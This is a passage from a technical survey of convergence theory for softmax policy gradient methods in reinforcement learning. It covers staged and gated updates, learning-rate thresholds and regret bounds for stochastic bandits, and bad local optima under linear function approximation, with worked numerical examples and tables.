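Klein and colleagues' DynPG keeps the plain softmax gradient but avoids the trap by training in stages. It trains the policy for the last decision first, then freezes it before adding an earlier one. While each stage trains, the expected reward after each action stays fixed, so the stage is an ordinary bandit problem in each state. If each stage starts from equal probabilities, the best action's probability only rises, so $c$ is at least $1/|\mathcal A|$ throughout.

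In the two-state example from 2020, where stopping gives a reward of 0.6, training both states together made the probability of continuing dip at first. If the later state is trained first, the right action there reaches a probability of 0.99 after about 130 updates. Continuing then has a value of 0.89, which is more than the reward for stopping, so its probability rises from the first update to the earlier state.

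For the grid, DynPG's bound is about $8\times10^{13}$ gradient steps, spread over 1,095 rounds with a stored policy for each. That is about two million times smaller than the bound for projected ascent and four billion times larger than the one for NPG. Much of the step count comes from accumulated errors. Every later decision is slightly wrong, so each round has to be far more accurate than the final target. The method also needs training episodes that start in every state, because it trains the policy for a late step before it has policies for the earlier steps that lead there.

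### The gated update

Mei and Osband leave the policy and the order of training alone and change the weight of each action in the gradient. They multiply an action's term by

$$w(a)=\sigma\!\left(\frac{A(a)\,\log(1/\pi(a))}{\kappa}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1, and $\kappa$ is a temperature. The quantity $\log(1/\pi(a))$ is the action's surprisal, and Mei and Osband call its product with the advantage "delight". A rare action with a positive advantage keeps nearly its full weight, while a rare action with a negative advantage gets almost none. As $\kappa$ tends to zero, the gate simply removes every action that is worse than average.

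Removing bad actions helps because, in the three-arm bandit, pulls of the worst arm are what give the second arm its positive advantage. After 100 plain softmax updates, when the probabilities are about 0.013, 0.95 and 0.037, the logits change at these rates:

| Arm | Plain gradient | Gated, $\kappa\to0$ |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.0017 | 0.0013 |
| Second | 0.0269 | −0.0002 |
| Worst | −0.0286 | −0.0011 |

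With the worst arm's term gone, the remaining terms push the policy towards arms that are better than average. Raising an arm's logit increases both its softmax weight and the sum that normalizes it, and these two effects nearly cancel for an arm that already has 95 percent of the probability.

Mei and Osband prove a bound on the time needed to escape from a corner where a suboptimal arm $j$ has almost all the probability. Let $\varepsilon_0$ be the probability of all the other arms together. In continuous time and with $\kappa\to0$, the best arm catches up with arm $j$, or the policy leaves the region where the theorem applies, within

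$$\frac{4K}{\Delta_{1j}\,\varepsilon_0}\,\log\frac{\pi_0(j)}{\pi_0(1)},$$

where $\Delta_{1j}$ is the difference in reward between the best arm and arm $j$. They describe this as logarithmic, and it is logarithmic in the ratio of the two probabilities. But there is also a factor of $1/\varepsilon_0$ in front, and the theorem requires the best arm to start with at least $\varepsilon_0/K$. The best arm's probability therefore lies between $\varepsilon_0/K$ and $\varepsilon_0$, and for a fixed number of arms the bound grows slightly faster than the inverse of that probability.

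The inverse dependence comes at least partly from the update rule itself, not just from the proof. Near the corner, the best arm's logit gains on arm $j$'s at a rate of about $2\Delta_{1j}\pi(1)$, which is proportional to the best arm's probability. From $\pi(1)=10^{-6}$ with a reward difference of 0.1, escape takes about 5 million units of time, the same as for a plain gradient when no arm is worse than arm $j$. NPG, which removes the factor $\pi(1)$ from the rate, takes about 140 units. The gate therefore eliminates the extra delay that bad arms cause, but not the delay caused by the best arm's low probability.

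The starting condition also excludes the start at 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94, because the best arm would need a probability of at least 0.02. In Mei and Osband's experiment the gated update still escapes from there much faster than the plain gradient, so the condition is stricter than it needs to be. Some condition is needed, though, because at probabilities of 0.001, 0.899 and 0.1 the second arm's logit rises about 65 times as fast as the best arm's, even with all bad arms removed. Near a corner, such points fill a small region of positive area, although Mei and Osband state that they have measure zero.

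Their global convergence theorems, for bandits and for tabular MDPs, apply to a different update, which multiplies each probability by $e^{\eta\max(A,0)}$ and renormalises. This is NPG with the negative advantages set to zero, so, like NPG, it has no factor of $\pi(a)$. The MDP theorem assumes a unique optimal policy and a minimum visit frequency for every state, and its 1/t rate has no explicit constant.

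The experiments are more encouraging than the theorems. In one, Mei and Osband trained a neural network for up to 10,000 steps to give the same wrong label to every image of a handwritten digit, then trained it with rewards for correct labels. After 10,000 steps of the second training, the plain gradient's error was higher the longer the network had been trained on the wrong label, while the gated update's error was about the same however long the first training had lasted. The tabular theorems don't cover such a network, because all images share its parameters. Mei and Osband give a small example in which this sharing makes the gated update converge to a worse policy than the plain gradient does.

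## Sampled gradients: learning rates, reward gaps and the number of actions

With exact gradients, NPG escapes a bad start far faster than plain softmax policy gradient. The ranking can reverse when the algorithm estimates the gradient from single pulls, because sampled NPG can settle on a wrong arm permanently, while plain softmax always leaves it eventually. Leaving can take impractically long, however, and most of the theory since 2023 concerns how small the learning rate $\eta$ (the step size) must be to make such delays rare.

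### How sampled NPG commits to one arm

Suppose two arms always give rewards of 1 and 0.5, and both logits start at 0. Exact NPG adds $\eta r(a)$ to the logit of each arm $a$. A program that receives only the reward $R$ of the arm it pulled estimates $r(a)$ as $R/\pi(a)$ for that arm and 0 for the other. These estimates are correct on average because the program pulls arm $a$ with probability $\pi(a)$.

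However, every pull of the worse arm raises its logit by at least $0.5\eta$ and leaves the better arm's logit unchanged. After $n$ such pulls in a row, the better arm's probability is at most $e^{-\eta n/2}$. These probabilities have a finite sum, so, as in Williams's two-armed example, the streak has a positive chance of never ending. With $\eta=1$ this happens in about 24 percent of runs, and with $\eta=0.4$ in about 4 percent.

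Plain softmax multiplies the same update by $1-\pi(a)$. As the worse arm becomes more likely, each further pull of it changes the policy less, and after $n$ straight pulls the better arm's probability has fallen only like $1/(\eta n)$. The sum of these probabilities over $n$ is infinite, so a streak of worse-arm pulls ends with probability one. With $\eta=1$, 100 straight pulls of the worse arm leave the better arm with a probability of about 0.01 under softmax and less than $10^{-22}$ under NPG.

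Chung and colleagues, and Mei and colleagues (2021), showed that sampled NPG can fail in this way. *Small steps no more* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2024) describes the same failure for normalized gradients, another method that speeds up convergence when gradients are exact.

### What baselines change

Subtracting the policy's true mean reward as a baseline removes the problem in this example. That mean lies between 0.5 and 1, so pulling the worse arm lowers its logit and pulling the better arm raises that arm's logit. Mei and colleagues (2022) proved a 1/t rate for NPG with this baseline and learning rates that shrink like 1/t. But a learning program doesn't know the true mean reward, and *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) calls the baseline unrealistic.

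Plain softmax converges without a baseline. The 2023 analysis shows that adding a baseline $b$ only improves the constants, because the bound on the noise then contains the square of the largest possible $|R-b|$ instead of the square of the largest possible $|R|$. If rewards lie between 0.8 and 1, a baseline of 0.9 reduces that square from 1 to 0.01.

A baseline can also slow learning. In simulations with 10 arms and a starting probability of 0.02 or 0.03 for the best arm, softmax did worse with the average past reward as its baseline than with no baseline. Mei and colleagues explain that a suboptimal arm dominates at first, so the baseline is close to that arm's reward and a pull of the best arm raises its logit only slightly. This explanation is incomplete, because removing the baseline also makes pulls of the other arms lower the best arm's logit more, and the average update is the same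 either way. The difference must come from how sampling noise affects individual runs.

### 2023: noise that fades without smaller steps

The usual analysis of sampled gradients compares the increase in expected reward from an update, about $\eta\|\nabla\bar r\|^2$, with the decrease that noise can cause, which is proportional to $\eta^2$. Near a corner the gradient shrinks to zero, and if the noise doesn't, the program has to keep reducing its learning rate.

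For softmax bandits, the noise does vanish. When one arm has nearly all the probability, the program usually pulls that arm, and the factor $1-\pi(a)$ makes the update tiny. For rewards between −1 and 1, Mei and colleagues prove that the sampled gradient $\hat g$ satisfies

$$\mathbb E\|\hat g\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{8K^{3/2}}{\Delta^2}\,\|\nabla\bar r\|.$$

The curvature of the expected reward is also at most three times the gradient norm. The harm from noise is proportional to the product of the two, so it shrinks as fast as the gain does. A small enough constant learning rate therefore raises the expected reward at every update. With $\eta=\Delta^2/(40K^{3/2})$, the 2023 theorem states that

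$$\mathbb E[\delta_t] \;\le\; \frac{80\,K^{3/2}}{\Delta^2\,\mathbb E[c^2]\;t},$$

where $\delta_t$ is the error after $t$ pulls. The optimal-action constant $c$ is now random, because it depends on the run. Summing the errors gives a regret proportional to $\log T$ after $T$ pulls.

In this theorem, $\Delta$ is the smallest difference in reward between any two arms, so two bad arms with nearly equal rewards are enough to make the learning rate tiny. For 10 arms and $\Delta=0.1$, the learning rate is $7.9\times10^{-6}$. With a uniform start, $c$ is at most 0.1, so the constant in front of $1/t$ is at least 25 million.

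The proof also has a flaw, which Baudry, Johnson and colleagues identified in *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for Bandits?* (2025). One step treats $c$ as independent of the current error, but errors are largest in the runs where the best arm's probability has become small. Their correction replaces $1/\mathbb E[c^2]$ with the largest value over time of $\mathbb E[1/\pi_t(a^*)^2]$. If the best arm's probability falls to $1/T$ in one run out of $T$, this expectation is about $T$, and the regret bound becomes useless. For two arms, Baudry and colleagues show that the expectation is at most 4, so the result still holds. They found no simple fix for more than two arms.

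### 2024: convergence at any constant learning rate

*Small steps no more* removes the limit on the learning rate, assuming no two arms have the same mean reward. With large steps, the expected reward no longer rises at every update, so the proof tracks how often the program pulls each arm.

The program must pull at least two arms infinitely often. Suppose it pulled only arm $i$ infinitely often. Then the other arms' probabilities would have a finite sum over time, and their logits would stay bounded. Each pull of arm $i$ changes that arm's logit by at most $\eta$ times the total probability of the other arms, so its logit would stay bounded too. But with bounded logits every arm keeps some minimum probability, so the program would pull all of them infinitely often, contradicting the assumption.

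With two arms, this means the program keeps sampling both, and the average update always favours the better one. *Small steps no more* shows that this drift eventually outweighs the noise, so with probability one, the program's chance of choosing the better arm tends to 1. A longer argument extends the result to any number of arms.

### Why certain convergence allows enormous regret

An algorithm can converge almost surely and still have large expected regret, because almost-sure convergence describes each run over unlimited time and expected regret is an average over runs at a fixed time. In the example with rewards of 1 and 0.5, the chance that softmax pulls only the worse arm for $T$ steps falls like $T^{-1/\eta}$. This tends to zero for every $\eta$, so with probability 1 a run eventually tries the better arm. With $\eta=5$, however, the chance falls only like $T^{-0.2}$, and about 4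 percent of runs still haven't tried the better arm after a million pulls. A run that has pulled only the worse arm for $T$ steps has lost $0.5T$, so expected regret grows at least like $T^{0.8}$.

Baudry and colleagues give a more extreme example with a different algorithm. It tries each arm once, then explores at step $t$ with probability $1/(t\log t)$ and otherwise pulls the arm with the best average so far. These probabilities sum to infinity, so every run eventually finds the best arm. But the chance of no exploration in $T$ steps is of order $1/\log T$, and the expected regret is at least of order $\Delta T/\log T$, which is almost linear in $T$.

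Softmax itself has linear regret if the learning rate is large relative to the horizon. Suppose one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4 and −1 otherwise, while the other always gives 0. With $\eta=14.5$, a reward of −1 on the first pull of the better arm cuts that arm's probability to about one in two million. Over a million pulls, the expected regret is at least 62,500, and the maximum possible is 500,000. *Small steps no more* cites experiments in which softmax policies still learned with a learning rate of 16,384.

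### The two-arm proof

For two arms, Baudry and colleagues found almost exactly where regret stops being logarithmic. Let $p_t$ be the better arm's probability and $\theta_t$ its logit. From equal starting logits, the other arm's logit is always $-\theta_t$. The expected regret is $\Delta$ times the expected sum of $1-p_t$, and the proof splits each term:

$$1-p_t \;=\; p_t(1-p_t)\;+\;(1-p_t)^2.$$

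The first part is easy to bound. The average update raises $\theta_t$ by $\eta\Delta\,p_t(1-p_t)$, so the first part, summed over time and multiplied by $\Delta$, equals $\mathbb E[\theta_{T+1}]/\eta$. The ratio $p_t/(1-p_t)=e^{2\theta_t}$ grows by at most a constant per step on average, so the logit grows at most logarithmically for any learning rate.

The second part measures failure, since it stays large only while the better arm is rare. Here the proof follows the inverse ratio $x_t=(1-p_t)/p_t=e^{-2\theta_t}$ and shows that

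$$\mathbb E_t[x_{t+1}] \;\le\; x_t - 2\eta\,(\Delta-\eta C_\eta)\,(1-p_t)^2,$$

where $\mathbb E_t$ averages over the next pull and $C_\eta$ is slightly above 1 for small $\eta$. The gap $\Delta$ comes from the drift towards the better arm. The term $\eta C_\eta$ comes from noise, because a random drop in the logit increases the exponential more than an equal rise decreases it. If the drift wins, $x_t$ falls on average. It starts at 1 and can't become negative, so the sum of all the falls is at most 1. Together the two parts give

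$$\text{expected regret} \;\le\; \frac{\log(1+4\eta\Delta T)}{2\eta} + \frac{\Delta}{2\eta(\Delta-\eta C_\eta)}.$$

With a reward gap of $\Delta=0.1$, the condition $\eta C_\eta<\Delta$ allows learning rates up to about 0.094. At $\eta=0.05$, the regret bound after a million pulls is about 120, compared with a regret of 50,000 from pulling the arms equally often. This bound has no hidden constant, unlike the 2023 bound.

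A user who doesn't know $\Delta$ can set $\eta=\sqrt{\log T/T}$, about 0.0037 for a million pulls. The regret is then at most of order $\sqrt{T\log T}$ for every gap.

### Above the threshold

Larger learning rates fail on a bandit where the better arm gives a reward of 1 or −1, with mean $\Delta$, and the other always gives 0. Only pulls of the better arm change the policy. If that arm's rewards happen to average $-\Delta$ for long enough, its probability falls below $1/(2T)$, and the program will probably never pull it again.

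A larger learning rate shortens the unlucky streak needed to do this damage. For $\Delta=0.1$, $\eta=0.2$ and $T=10^6$ pulls, fewer than 400 bad pulls are enough. The chance of such a streak is roughly $T^{-\Delta/\eta}$, so the regret is at least about $T^{1-\Delta/\eta}$ once $\eta$ exceeds $\Delta$ by a small margin. To guarantee logarithmic regret with a constant learning rate, the learner therefore needs to know a lower bound on the gap, and it usually doesn't.

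Baudry and colleagues tested this on two arms that both pay 1 or −1, with means 0.1 and 0, in 10,000 runs per learning rate. They counted a run as failed if it lost more than pulling the arms equally often would:

| Learning rate | Regret expected from the theory | Failed after 5,000 pulls | Failed after 20,000 pulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Logarithmic | 0.7% | 0.06% |
| 0.1 | At the threshold | 2.3% | 0.5% |
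| 0.2 | About $T^{0.5}$ | 7.6% | 3.6% |
| 0.5 | About $T^{0.8}$ | 19.9% | 15.5% |

With a learning rate of 0.05, nearly all the failures were gone by the second check, but with 0.5 most of them remained. A second experiment used 10 arms, eight of which always gave a reward of −1. About 30 percent of runs failed with a learning rate of 0.5. In the runs that succeeded, regret was roughly proportional to $1/\eta$, so raising the learning rate $\eta$ reduced regret in a typical run but increased the average regret over all runs.

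### Why more arms require smaller steps

With $K$ arms, the learning rate must also shrink in proportion to $1/K$. Baudry and colleagues prove this with an easy bandit, in which the best arm always gives a reward of 0 and every other arm gives $-\Delta$. Softmax's regret on this bandit is about $\log T/\eta$ for any $K$. A classical theorem by Lai and Robbins implies that an algorithm with low regret on every bandit must keep testing each of the $K-1$ other arms, which adds regret proportional to $(K-1)\log T$. If $\eta$ is much above $2/(K-1)$, softmax has less regret than this on the easy bandit, so it must have polynomial regret on some other bandit.

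This is because the best arm's logit moves in the same way whether there is one other arm or $K-1$ identical ones, and the other arms share a fixed amount of exploration. Walton and Denisov's algorithm SAMBA changes probabilities directly and treats the leading arm differently. For rewards of 0 or 1, it has logarithmic regret with a learning rate limit of $\Delta$, which does not depend on $K$.

Baudry and colleagues prove logarithmic regret for softmax with $K>2$ arms, but only when all suboptimal arms have the same gap $\Delta$ and $\eta C_\eta<2\Delta/(K+2)$. They conjecture that the general threshold is near $2\Delta/K$.

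### March 2026: two good arms among many bad ones

Unequal gaps introduce a new difficulty, which Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, analysed in continuous time. His model replaces separate pulls with a smooth process that has the same average motion and noise level. With two arms, the average update always widens the better arm's lead. With more arms, the difference between the logits of the best arm and arm $a$ changes at the average rate

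$$\eta\big[\pi(a)\,\Delta_a + (\pi(a^*)-\pi(a))\,\bar\Delta\big],$$

where $\Delta_a$ is arm $a$'s gap and $\bar\Delta$ is the policy's current expected loss per pull. This is negative if the best arm has fallen behind and $\bar\Delta$ is large. With 10 arms and gaps of 0, 0.1 and eight times 1, a uniform policy loses 0.81 per pull. As soon as the best arm is about 12 percent less likely than the second, the average update favours the second.

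Exact gradients never lead to this situation from a uniform start, but noise can. As the program stops choosing the bad arms, the logits of both good arms rise quickly, and whichever is ahead rises faster. In Lattimore's approximation, the early difference between their logits has a mean of $2\Delta$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt\eta$, both multiplied by the same growing factor. For $\Delta=0.01$, the worse of the two good arms is ahead about 42 percent of the time if $\eta=\Delta$ and 2 percent if $\eta=\Delta^2$. By the time the bad arms are gone, the good arm that is behind may be sampled too rarely to recover.

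Lattimore proves that the regret on such a bandit is linear in the horizon $n$ if $\eta$ is above a constant times $\Delta^2$ and the number of arms is at least of order $\log(n/\Delta)$. He also proves that the regret is at most of order $K\log K\log n/\eta$ if $\eta\le\Delta^2/(8\log(2n^2))$. In simulations of the ordinary algorithm with $\Delta=0.002$, runs split between the two good arms as predicted. With only three arms they didn't split this way, and Lattimore believes that the linear lower bound fails in that case.

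Lattimore's second paper that month, *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026), extended the upper bound to separate pulls for $\eta\le\Delta_{\min}^2/(120\,\Delta_{\max}\log(nK))$, where $\Delta_{\min}$ and $\Delta_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest gaps. This limit doesn't contain $1/K$. It doesn't contradict the earlier requirement, which applies to a fixed learning rate as the horizon goes to infinity, because Lattimore's learning rate shrinks as the horizon grows.

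### July 2026: a larger learning rate and an exponential constant

*Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (Jia and Ouyang, 2026) proved logarithmic regret for learning rates of order $\Delta/K$, even when the gaps differ. In continuous time with unit noise, its limit on the learning rate is exactly the conjectured $2\Delta/K$. This seems at first to contradict Lattimore's linear regret result, since $\Delta/K$ can be far larger than $\Delta^2$.

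The explanation is an additive constant in the regret bound that grows exponentially with the number of arms. The two-arm proof tracked the ratio $(1-p)/p$. With more arms, the ratio of one bad arm's probability to the best arm's can rise on average, so Jia and Ouyang multiply these ratios together within every nonempty subset of the suboptimal arms and take a weighted sum of the products. This sum falls on average, but it has $2^{K-1}-1$ terms, and its starting value appears in the regret bound.

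Lattimore's bandit needs a number of arms proportional to $\log(n/\Delta)$, and a term exponential in that number can exceed the horizon. Both theorems can therefore hold, with regret that grows linearly for a very long time and logarithmically only after that.

Jia and Ouyang also prove almost-sure convergence at any learning rate in continuous time. They note that this does not imply logarithmic regret, because of rare runs.

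### The permitted learning rates side by side

The following table applies the theorems to 10 arms, a smallest gap of 0.1 and a million pulls. The largest gap is 1, except where all gaps are 0.1. An algorithm can therefore lose at most a million in total, or 100,000 when all gaps are 0.1.

| Theorem | Gaps assumed | Largest learning rate | Regret bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mei and colleagues (2023) | Every two arms differ by at least 0.1 | $7.9\times10^{-6}$ | At least 7 million, with a flawed proof |
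| *Small steps no more* | No two arms equal | Any constant | No bound on expected regret |
| Baudry and colleagues | All equal | 0.0165 | 15,000 plus an unspecified constant |
| Lattimore, continuous time | One best arm | $4.4\times10^{-5}$ | Order of 7 million |
| Lattimore, separate pulls | Any | $5.2\times10^{-6}$ | Order of 60 million |
| Lattimore, separate pulls | All equal | $5.2\times10^{-5}$ | Order of 6 million |
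| Jia and Ouyang, separate pulls | One best arm | 0.0091 | 7,000 plus $4\times10^{14}$ |

(The first and third rows allow rewards between −1 and 1, while the theorems for separate pulls in the last three rows assume rewards between 0 and 1. Lattimore's continuous-time theorem assumes Gaussian noise.)

None of the bounds for unequal gaps is useful for a run of a million pulls. Yet in the 10-arm experiment, softmax with learning rates of 0.01 and 0.02 had logarithmic average regret within 20,000 pulls, so the bounds are very loose for a bandit of this size. With the same $K$ and $\Delta$, any learning rate above about 0.18 leads to polynomial regret on some bandit.

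### Sampled gradients in MDPs

The bandit proofs rely on the best arm's advantage never being negative. In an MDP, the best action's advantage can be negative early in training, as on Li and colleagues' chain, and sampling noise can then reduce that action's probability even further. Most convergence theorems for sampled gradients in MDPs therefore change the objective or add assumptions.

Mei and colleagues compare the main results up to 2022. Zhang and co-authors (2020) proved that REINFORCE with a log barrier and learning rates of order $1/\sqrt t$ has an average regret of roughly $1/\sqrt t$. Ding, Zhang and Lavaei (2021) used an entropy bonus and needed about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ samples for an error of $\varepsilon$. A different group, led by Junyu Zhang, obtained the same exponent in 2021 by limiting the size of each update and reducing the variance of the gradient estimates.

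Yuan and colleagues show that about $\varepsilon^{-3}$ samples are enough to approach the best value, assuming a bound on the size of the sampled gradients and a weak form of gradient domination. For $\varepsilon=0.01$, $\varepsilon^{-2}$ is $10^4$ samples and $\varepsilon^{-3}$ is $10^6$, but the factors multiplying these powers can matter much more.

The regularisation keeps action probabilities away from zero, so the proofs don't depend on the random constant $c$. But the log barrier still requires the starting states used in training to cover the states the optimal policy visits, as it does with exact gradients.

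On the 10×10 grid, the log-barrier proof with exact gradients requires a gradient norm below about $7.5\times10^{-8}$ for an error of 1. If a single sampled gradient typically differs from the true gradient by 1, measuring one gradient that precisely requires averaging about $2\times10^{14}$ samples. Stochastic methods don't need to measure each gradient so accurately, because errors average out over many updates, but they still have to distinguish the same small gradient from the noise.

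## Function approximation: policies that share parameters across states

Most of the guarantees so far assume that every state has its own logits. In a large problem, a table of these logits would be too big to store. The policy would also learn almost nothing, because training rarely visits the same state twice and experience in one state doesn't change the logits of another. Practical policies therefore compute the logits for all states from a limited number of shared parameters, an approach called function approximation.

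The simplest kind is the log-linear policy. It describes each state and action by a vector of $d$ features, $\phi(s,a)$, and weights them with one parameter vector $\theta$:

$$\pi_\theta(a|s) = \frac{e^{\theta\cdot\phi(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\theta\cdot\phi(s,b)}}.$$

A tabular softmax policy is the special case with a separate feature for each state-action pair. A neural network replaces $\theta\cdot\phi(s,a)$ with a nonlinear function of its weights.

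The tabular proofs rely on gradient domination, which can fail when states share parameters. It holds for tabular policies because they can move towards the best-looking action in every state at once. With shared parameters, a change that helps in one state may do harm in another, and the gradient can vanish even though the policy class contains a much better policy.

### A bad local optimum with two states

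Bhandari and Russo show this with an MDP that has a left state and a right state. In either one, the program can go left or go right, and it wants to keep its total cost low:

| | Cost of going left | Cost of going right |
|---|---|---|
| In the left state | 1 | 2 |
| In the right state | 2 | 0 |

The policy has one parameter $\theta$, the probability of going right, which it uses in both states. *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes* (DeWeese and Qu, 2026) uses the same example with $\gamma=0.8$ and starts 60 percent of episodes in the left state. Always going right is optimal. From the left state, going right incurs a cost of 2 once and nothing afterwards, while staying on the left incurs a cost of 1 per step, for a discounted total of 5.

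Solving for the expected cost gives $5+9\theta-12\theta^2$ from the left state and $6+6\theta-12\theta^2$ from the right. The average over starting states is

$$J(\theta) = 5.4 + 7.8\,\theta - 12\,\theta^2.$$

This objective is 5.4 at $\theta=0$, rises to about 6.7 at $\theta=0.325$, and falls to 1.2 at $\theta=1$. Gradient descent from any $\theta$ below 0.325 therefore ends at "always go left", where the objective is 4.5 times its value under the optimal policy.

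The slope of 7.8 at $\theta=0$ is the sum of two effects. A policy that goes left spends 4.6 of its 5 discounted steps in the left state. Going right once from that state adds 1.8 more cost than staying, because crossing over has a cost of 2 and so does coming back. In the right state, going right once lowers the cost by 1.2, but the policy spends only 0.4 discounted steps there. The slope is therefore 4.6 × 1.8 − 0.4 × 1.2 = 7.8.

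Better coverage doesn't help. The slope at $\theta=0$ is 9 if every episode starts on the left and 6 if every episode starts on the right, so it is positive for any mixture. Separate parameters for each state would help, because the policy could first learn to stay in the right-hand state. The total cost of crossing from the left would then be 2 instead of 6.8.

### Which policy classes are closed under improvement

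Bhandari and Russo's proof that every stationary point is optimal doesn't apply here, because it requires the class to contain the result of every policy iteration step, a condition they call closure under policy improvement. In the example, a policy iteration step from "always go left" gives "stay where you are", since staying is better in both states if the policy goes left afterwards. A policy that ignores the state can't stay put in both states, so the class isn't closed, although it contains the optimal policy.

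Complete tables, linear controllers for LQR and threshold rules for the stopping problem are all closed under policy improvement. The proof also requires that the one-step improvement problem have no bad stationary points of its own, and these classes meet that condition. Bhandari and Russo add the class of policies that act greedily on a family of value functions, which is closed if the family can fit the $Q$-function of every policy.

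This condition is demanding because the features must fit the values of every policy, including bad ones, and nothing in the structure of an ordinary neural network ensures that they do. Bhandari and Russo also bound the error of stationary points when the policy class contains only an approximate improvement step.

In finite-horizon problems where the policy has separate parameters for each time step, it is enough for the class to contain an optimal policy, provided that training episodes can start at every stage and the one-step problems under optimal future play have no suboptimal stationary points. The proof works backwards, showing that at a stationary point the last decision must be optimal, then the one before it, and so on. This result wouldn't cover the two-state example, because on the last step the best action is to stay in the current state, and no policy in the class does that.

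### Optimization error plus approximation error

Agarwal and colleagues compare the learned policy with any comparator policy, without requiring the class to be closed. Their bound includes an error term for what the features can't represent. Their algorithm, Q-NPG, is a variant of the natural policy gradient for log-linear policies. At each update it fits a linear function $w\cdot\phi(s,a)$ to $Q^\pi(s,a)$, using least squares on the states and actions that the current policy produces, and then adds $\eta w$ to $\theta$.

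For a suitable step size, the best of the first $T$ policies has an expected gap from the comparator of at most

$$\frac{BW}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2\log|\mathcal A|}{T}} \;+\; 2\sqrt{\frac{|\mathcal A|\,\kappa\,\epsilon_{\text{stat}}}{(1-\gamma)^3}} \;+\; \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{|\mathcal A|\,\epsilon_{\text{bias}}}.$$

The number of states doesn't appear. These quantities take its place:

- $B$ and $W$ limit the lengths of the feature vectors and of the fitted weight vector.
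- $\epsilon_{\text{stat}}$ is the extra squared error in the fit that comes from having finitely many samples.
- $\kappa$, the relative condition number, compares the comparator's states with the training starts, one direction in feature space at a time. It is large if the comparator relies on a direction that training hardly covers.
- $\epsilon_{\text{bias}}$, the transfer error, is the squared error of the best linear fit, measured on the comparator's states instead of the current policy's.

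The feature dimension $d$ enters through the condition number $\kappa$. Agarwal and colleagues prove that some distribution of starting states and actions always gives $\kappa\le d$. This distribution uses at most $d^2$ state-action pairs, and a designer can construct it from the features alone, without knowing which states the optimal policy visits. The algorithm still needs a simulator that can start in the chosen states.

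The optimization term falls like $1/\sqrt T$, which is slower than the $1/T$ of tabular NPG. For $\gamma=0.99$, four actions, $B=1$ and $W=100$ (enough to represent values up to 100), reducing this term to 1 takes about 280 million updates, compared with 20,000 for the tabular bound. Halving the estimation term takes 16 times as many samples per update in the version of the algorithm that Agarwal and colleagues analyse.

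More updates or samples do not reduce the transfer error, so it sets a floor on the error bound. In linear MDPs, where suitable features describe the rewards and transitions exactly, the transfer error is zero, and the guarantee depends polynomially on the number of features and not on the number of states.

### How a small fitting error grows

A program can't measure the transfer error during training, because it fits its values on its own states. What it can estimate is the approximation error $\epsilon_{\text{approx}}$, the squared error of the best fit on those states. Agarwal and colleagues convert one into the other using a mismatch coefficient $D$, here the largest ratio between state-action frequencies, and the last term becomes

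$$2\sqrt{\frac{|\mathcal A|\,D\,\epsilon_{\text{approx}}}{(1-\gamma)^3}}.$$

On the 10×10 grid with four actions, $\gamma=0.99$ and uniform training starts, $D$ is about 83, and the formula multiplies the root-mean-square fitting error by about 36,000. If that error is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 100, the bound is about 3,600, although no policy can be more than 100 below the best. To guarantee a policy within 1 of the best, the fitting error would need to be at most about 0.00003.

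If the transfer error itself were known to be this small, the multiplier would be only 400. The conversion raises the multiplier so much because it allows for the possibility that all of the fitting error is in states that the optimal policy visits often and the current policy rarely visits.

The two-state example comes close to this worst case. Suppose the current policy almost always goes left. Standard NPG fits advantages instead of $Q$, and with one shared parameter it uses a single number for how much worse going right is in both states. The best fit is 1.56, the average of 1.8 in the left state and −1.2 in the right state, weighted by visits. The squared error on the policy's own data is nearly zero, because the policy almost never goes right. But the optimal policy spends 88 percent of its discounted time in the right state, where the fit has the wrong sign, and the transfer error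 is about 6.7.

For standard NPG, the last term of the bound is $\sqrt{\epsilon_{\text{bias}}}/(1-\gamma)$, which is about 13 here, while the actual gap is 4.2. The theorem is therefore consistent with the bad local optimum, but a program that checked only its own fitting error would not detect the problem.

### Very wide networks

NPG for a neural network solves the same kind of regression, with the gradient of the network's output as the features. These features change whenever the weights do, which is the main obstacle to extending the theory. Bhandari and Russo describe a 2019 result by Wang and co-authors that avoids this obstacle for two-layer networks. If the network is wide enough, each weight needs to move only slightly, and the network stays close to its linear approximation around the starting weights. It then behaves like a kernel method, a linear model with a very large fixed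 set of features.

The width therefore has to grow until the error of the linear approximation is small compared with the accuracy the theorem guarantees. A network in this regime hardly changes its features during training, so the result doesn't explain networks that succeed by learning new features.

### Nearly equal errors and opposite outcomes

*Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Mei and colleagues, 2025) shows that approximation error doesn't predict whether plain softmax policy gradient succeeds, although additive bounds suggest that a small error makes a set of features good. The result is for bandits with known rewards, where the approximation error is the distance between the reward vector and the closest linear function of the features.

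Their Examples 1 and 2 have four arms with rewards 9, 8, 7 and 6, and the same four feature vectors assigned to different arms. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods*, give a third assignment:

| Feature vector | Reward in Example 1 | Reward in Example 2 | Reward in the third assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −2), down | 9 | 9 | 8 |
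| (−1, 0), left | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| (0, 1), up | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| (2, 0), right | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| **Approximation error** | 14.23 | 14.32 | 14.56 |
| **Softmax policy gradient** | Reaches 9 from any start | Can get stuck at 8 | Reached 9 |
| **NPG** | Reaches 9 | Reaches 9 | Gets stuck at 8 |

All three errors are far larger than 3, the most any policy can lose, so an additive bound guarantees nothing in these cases.

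The arms' directions explain the softmax results. When $\theta$ is large and points in an arm's direction, the policy almost always pulls that arm. In Example 1, every arm except the best has a neighbour with a higher reward, so the policy can keep improving as $\theta$ turns from right to up to left to down. In Example 2, the arm with reward 8 is up, its neighbours have rewards 7 and 6, and the best arm, with reward 9, is directly opposite. Moving from the arm with reward 8 to the best arm means passing through worse policies, which gradient ascent does not do.

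Convergence can still be slow in the good case. In one run on Example 1, softmax policy gradient took 8.5 million updates, while NPG took 85 with the same step size.

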